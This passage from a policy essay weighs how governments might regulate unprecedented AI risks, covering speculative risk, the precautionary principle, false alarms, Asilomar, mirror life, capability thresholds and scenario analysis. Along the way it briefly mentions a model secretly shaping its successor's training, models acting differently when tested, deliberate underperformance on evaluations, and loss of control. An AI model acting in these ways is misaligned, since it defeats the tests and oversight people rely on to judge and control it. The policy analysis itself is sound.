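The break-ins of 2026 gave officials something to investigate. If a model were secretly shaping the training of its successor, officials might have no incident to investigate until it was too late, and they would have to decide using arguments, tests and estimates. People disagree about how far to trust such evidence, and about whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

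### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size may be zero and further research could tell. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. By contrast, they think a 10 percent estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects that the future is still open, which more observation is unlikely to change. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because the case for it relies on assumptions that research could confirm or refute.

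They also distrust numerical estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The result of a cost-benefit analysis that uses such an estimate depends mostly on which forecaster the regulator asked.

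Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project object that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are no better founded than those of AI catastrophe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would put each risk at either 0 or 100 percent, but everyone else has to argue about base rates and about unknown facts that could be decisive, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents.

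Their second objection is that the distinction would mislead officials even if it were coherent. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world rarely changes so fast, and that the worst scenarios needed unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. The growthers were right, but Alexander and his colleagues acknowledge that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. They want officials to act on their best estimate and not to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety.

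The first objection is largely right about probabilities. COVID-19 is a weaker example, because by March 2020 the virus had already killed thousands of people and epidemiologists could learn from earlier pandemics. It shows the danger of waiting for certainty while a threat grows exponentially, but not how to judge a risk without precedent. Alexander and his colleagues also concede that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell officials to neglect speculative risks.

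The distinction is still useful because it gives officials a reason to fund research. But a capable model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when observed in a test, and researchers can only study models that already exist. Officials may therefore have to decide before the research gives them an answer.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) offers a more practical scheme. It uses "risk" when people know both the harm and its probability, "uncertainty" when they know the kind of harm but not its probability, and "ignorance" when they do not know what harm to look for. Loss of control of AI is a case of uncertainty in this sense. Mesothelioma before 1959 and ozone loss before 1974 were cases of ignorance. The agency recommends responding to ignorance with long-term monitoring and attention to properties that often lead to trouble, such as how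 long a chemical persists in the environment.

### Extraordinary interventions and resilience

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observes that new technologies normally go through a chaotic period before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did in the United States. He doubts that catching up later is good enough for a technology that might improve itself, unlike cars, which "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also argues that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He thinks governments must therefore adopt extraordinary rules that "prevent private companies from selling their products and services" when these are too dangerous.

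Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judge how extraordinary a government intervention is by three features: whether it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They do not rule out such interventions, but they want a stronger justification the more of these features an intervention has.

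Applying their test to particular measures gives mixed results.

| Measure | Comes before demonstrated harm | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Largely | No | No |
| Order against Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Probably | Yes, if the fear was misuse | Yes |
| A statute requiring licences for models that might escape control | Yes | No | No |

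The last row matters most here. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about misuse, where a criminal causes the harm and the AI company only supplied a tool. If the risk is that a company will lose control of its own model, the company is directly responsible, and much of their objection to burdening it no longer applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the burden of restricting AI with that of controlling nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of these weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, international inspections and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would eventually have to license models and restrict what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the United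 States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience. After the first internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and issued fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and defenders have gained a lot from them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which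 would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

The attacks of autumn 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, since Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders at most a few months' head start. But even a short head start can be valuable if defenders use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access for defenders may help in the short run. They also admit that resilience needs many institutions to work together and that the US government is bad at this. The main gap in their argument is irreversible harm, because a society can recover from a wave of hacking, but resilience does little against a disaster from which nobody recovers.

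### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose precautions cost 1 unit, a catastrophe for which nobody has prepared costs 100, and there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. Officials who act now pay 1. If they wait and the danger is real, a usable warning comes with probability *w*, and they then pay 1 and prevent the catastrophe. Without a warning they lose 100. The expected cost of waiting is

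0.05 × (*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 100) = 0.05 × (100 − 99*w*).

This is 5 if no warning can come and about 2.5 if there is a 50 percent chance of one. Waiting has a lower expected loss than acting only when *w* exceeds about 81 percent.

The example assumes that precautions always work and cost the same whether taken early or late, that warnings leave enough time to act, and that officials always respond to them. It also ignores false alarms. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the answer.

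| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper when *w* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| The chance that the danger is real is 1% | 0% |
| The chance that the danger is real is 10% | 91% |
| Precautions cost 5, early or late | 0% |
| Officials respond to 90% of usable warnings | 90% |
| Officials respond to 80% of usable warnings | Never cheaper |
| Early action works half the time, but a later warning gives a second chance | 61% |
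| Early action works half the time, with no second chance | 30% |

Unheeded warnings considerably weaken the case for waiting. If a warning comes 90 percent of the time, officials heed it 90 percent of the time and late action then works 90 percent of the time, all three happen only 73 percent of the time, and the expected loss from waiting is about 1.4. Those figures are optimistic, given what happened after the near-failure of LTCM and the 2013 near miss over Washington.

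Doubts about whether early action would work favor waiting. A regulator who restricts the wrong thing bears the cost of the precaution and may still face the catastrophe. In the last row, early action is worthwhile only if later warnings are unlikely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that strict controls are very expensive, waiting is better at a 5 percent risk even if a warning is improbable.

Their complaint about probabilities is also reasonable here, since raising the estimated chance that the danger is real from 1 to 10 percent reverses the answer for most values of *w*. But officials who decline to estimate that chance and wait are in effect betting that it is low. If there is an even chance of a usable warning, waiting is better only when the chance that the danger is real is below about 2 percent.

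Research can be worth a lot in such a case. If a study could show for certain whether the danger was real, officials would need to pay for precautions only 5 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 0.05. The study would be worth up to 0.95, nearly as much as the precautions cost, if it finished in time.

The European Environment Agency reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It said the level of proof officials require should depend on the size of the harm, the benefits of the activity, the alternatives, and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. It also counted the losses from too much precaution, including abandoned innovations and lines of research.

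### How often early action proves unnecessary

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. The strictest form of the precautionary principle is useless because it forbids both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible milder versions are difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The remaining practical question is how often governments that acted early turned out to be wrong.

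Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if an authority had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not there. Only four cases passed:

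- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was unsettled. In the rest, nobody had regulated anything, the critics had looked at only part of the danger, or the dispute was about replacing one risk with another. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which contains the study, concludes in its summary that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored.

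The 1976 swine flu scare shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and officials believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccine, and 40 million people received it. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

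The flu epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of an epidemic was above roughly 2 to 3.5 percent. This leaves out the harm from the vaccine, but officials in March 1976 could reasonably have put the chance higher. Their clearer mistake was to neglect a cheaper option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until clearer signs of an epidemic appeared. The committee hardly discussed this, partly because some members thought distribution would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

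Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in an earlier version of the study label many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody has shown any harm. The Scientific Alliance, in an opinion piece on the Cambridge Network site, objected that the study's definition makes false alarms hard to find, and that its list treats the dangers of genetically modified crops as an open question. It also complained that the study described the MMR vaccine scare as unsettled. That complaint was at least partly wrong, because Hansen and Tickner discuss the scare as an alarm that led to no regulation, and they report that large studies found no link with autism.

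Nuclear power is a more serious difficulty. In *Radical Optionality*, the lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that excessive regulation of reactors has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Hansen and Tickner do not count nuclear power as a false alarm. They point out that reactor accidents and waste are real dangers, and that American utilities were already cancelling and delaying plants for financial reasons before Three Mile Island. Both accounts may be partly right. A rule can respond to a real danger and still do more harm than good, but Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm excludes such rules.

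The 88 are complaints that critics published, not a sample of precautionary rules, so four out of 88 also doesn't show how often early action goes wrong. A low failure rate is not necessarily good either, because a government whose precautions nearly all turn out to be justified is probably waiting too long. In the example of waiting, a government with little hope of a warning should act on a 5 percent risk, even though 19 out of 20 such precautions would prove unnecessary.

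### Two cases of restraint before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill from this, but some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

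About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments scientists had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The group also agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

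Government scientists then tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory. They found that the DNA in this form was far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the rules substantially in 1979. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this was a speculative risk that research largely resolved, and restraint allowed time for that research.

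The general pause lasted about seven months, but some work on viruses had to wait for years, and the rules had odd effects. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because American rules required a level of security it could not get at home. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. That year the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria using synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the episode was a mistake. But the pause and the rules evidently did not stop the technology, and officials could loosen the rules as they learned more.

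Scientists are now trying something similar with mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and said nobody should do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

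This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to create the hazard, whereas OSHA bears that burden itself when it wants to limit a workplace dust. Following the warning has required little sacrifice so far. Some of the signatories gave up their own hopes of building mirror cells, but nobody has lost a product. The group also did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The sacrifice will grow if scientists decide to stop at an earlier stage. At meetings in 2025 they discussed whether to stop short of building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would help both drug-makers and anyone trying to build a mirror organism.

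Mirror life is an easy case because precautions require little sacrifice, and the first accident might be irreversible, so nobody should count on a usable warning. AI is harder in several ways. Companies already earn large revenues from the systems, a rival that ignored a pause could gain a great deal, and the feared ability may arrive as part of a generally useful model. Berg's colleagues could name the experiments to put off, but AI developers do not know in advance which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so they have to look for it as they go.

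### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is meant to guide decisions about a risk with no track record. For example, a developer might promise in advance that if a model can give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until its safeguards withstand expert attack. Such rules are often called if-then commitments. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on what to do if a model reaches the threshold. Developers also avoid the expense of the strictest precautions while models remain weak, and can act before anyone is harmed.

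The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose the developer tests every three months, needs five months to put its precautions in place, and sees the relevant ability double every four months. The ability could quadruple in the eight months between one test and the precautions being ready, so the developer should set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every two months, the threshold would need to be a sixteenth of that level. Faster progress therefore means triggering precautions earlier, when the evidence of danger is weaker and false alarms are more likely.

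Scores can also jump past a threshold, as they did when OpenAI's models went from never taking over the Zero Energy network to always doing so. A rule based on complete takeovers would have given no warning, though one based on the separate steps might have. Measurement error can make it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so if strict precautions had been required at a factor of two, nobody could have said with confidence whether they applied.

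Some abilities are hard to measure safely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This was useful evidence about the models of the time, but not about what the same teams might manage later with more practice or a better model. The threshold would fail altogether if a model deliberately underperformed in tests.

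Lawmakers often use a stand-in for a model's ability, such as training cost, because it is easier to measure, but stand-ins go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's $100 million threshold would have required a new bill. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations may become outdated in the same way, as developers learn to do more with less computing. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, though they acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power.

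### Scenario analysis

A threshold covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Scenario analysis tries to identify more of them by describing in detail disasters that have not happened. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta containing 100 pounds of explosive and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specified the street corner, wind, date and time (11 a.m.).

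Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team would write scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly, and decision-makers would use the combined results. The proposal relies on a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, a disaster that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $40 billion adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss.

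Disasters fall into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who relies on history alone counts only the first group, and so estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero. Each round of scenario-writing moves some disasters from the third group into the second, which improves the estimate but never makes it complete.

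Separating the writers from the underwriters guards against the common error of believing a story more because it is detailed. Each added detail makes the story less probable, because more things have to happen. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 3 percent chance. An underwriter who did not write the story is more likely to notice this. A detailed scenario also helps people who disagree with the probability assigned to it, because it shows where someone could intervene.

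Insurers can estimate the loss in the Atlanta example fairly well, even if they can only guess at the chance of an attack, because they know what buildings cost, what they have insured and how radioactive dust spreads. For a loss of control over AI, they would have to guess at both. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective probabilities applies to underwriters too, and putting the guesses into a formal model may make them look firmer than they are. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate this deep uncertainty. The method is probably more useful for finding overlooked dangers and weak defences than for deciding how much to spend on them.

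### Building the capacity to act in advance

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid strict regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, an approach they call "radical optionality". Their case rests on four assumptions: transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, governments will have to oversee it in some way because of its military uses, and the capacity to oversee it takes years to build.

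They distrust early rules because governments predict technology badly. A 1992 American law on home taping, for example, was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, because people began copying music on personal computers. But waiting for an emergency is no better if the government then has no experts, no information and no legal authority. Their plan therefore consists mostly of things that would help in almost any future:

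- Companies would report test results and security measures confidentially to the government, publish less sensitive information, and later submit to audits.
- Employees could warn officials about serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even where the company had broken no law.
- Governments would hire far more technical experts, and perhaps keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies.
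- Official testing bodies would get a permanent legal basis and more money. Britain's already has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.
- Governments would set detailed security standards to protect model weights from theft.

The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock would accept a high level of public spending. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the expense many times over. This may be true of the plan as a whole, but the same argument would justify almost any expense, so officials can't easily use it to choose between a testing laboratory and a reserve of experts.

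Preparing for a warning can have a lower expected cost than either acting now or waiting unprepared. In the earlier example, if preparation costs 0.2 and raises the chance that the government gets a usable warning and acts on it from 50 to 90 percent, the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.05 × (100 − 99 × 0.9), or about 0.75, compared with 1 for acting now and about 2.5 for waiting unprepared. If preparation raised the chance only to 80 percent, the expected cost would be 1.24, and acting now would be cheaper. Preparation must raise the chance to about 85 percent to match acting now, which is a demanding standard for any government.

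A government with the capacity to act on a risk may still be slow to use it. OSHA had experts, legal authority and a recommended limit for silica, and still took decades to act. Winter and Bullock do not say what evidence should make a government stop preparing and start restricting, so in a crisis officials could keep gathering information while a company argued that the case was unproven. Governments could fix this by adding thresholds to the plan, though thresholds bring measurement problems. Legislators can also take capacity away, as Congress did in 1998 when it stopped the CFTC from making rules on derivatives. In the United States, most of the plan needs new laws, and Congress passed only 27 in 2023.

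Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because they fear abuse. They acknowledge that such powers would be the most useful tool if a model escaped control, but they think the Trump administration has already misused existing powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. Their plan would give officials a much better chance of recognising a danger in time, but stopping a model within days would still require a power like the one the Commerce Department used in June 2026, which nobody had designed for that purpose.
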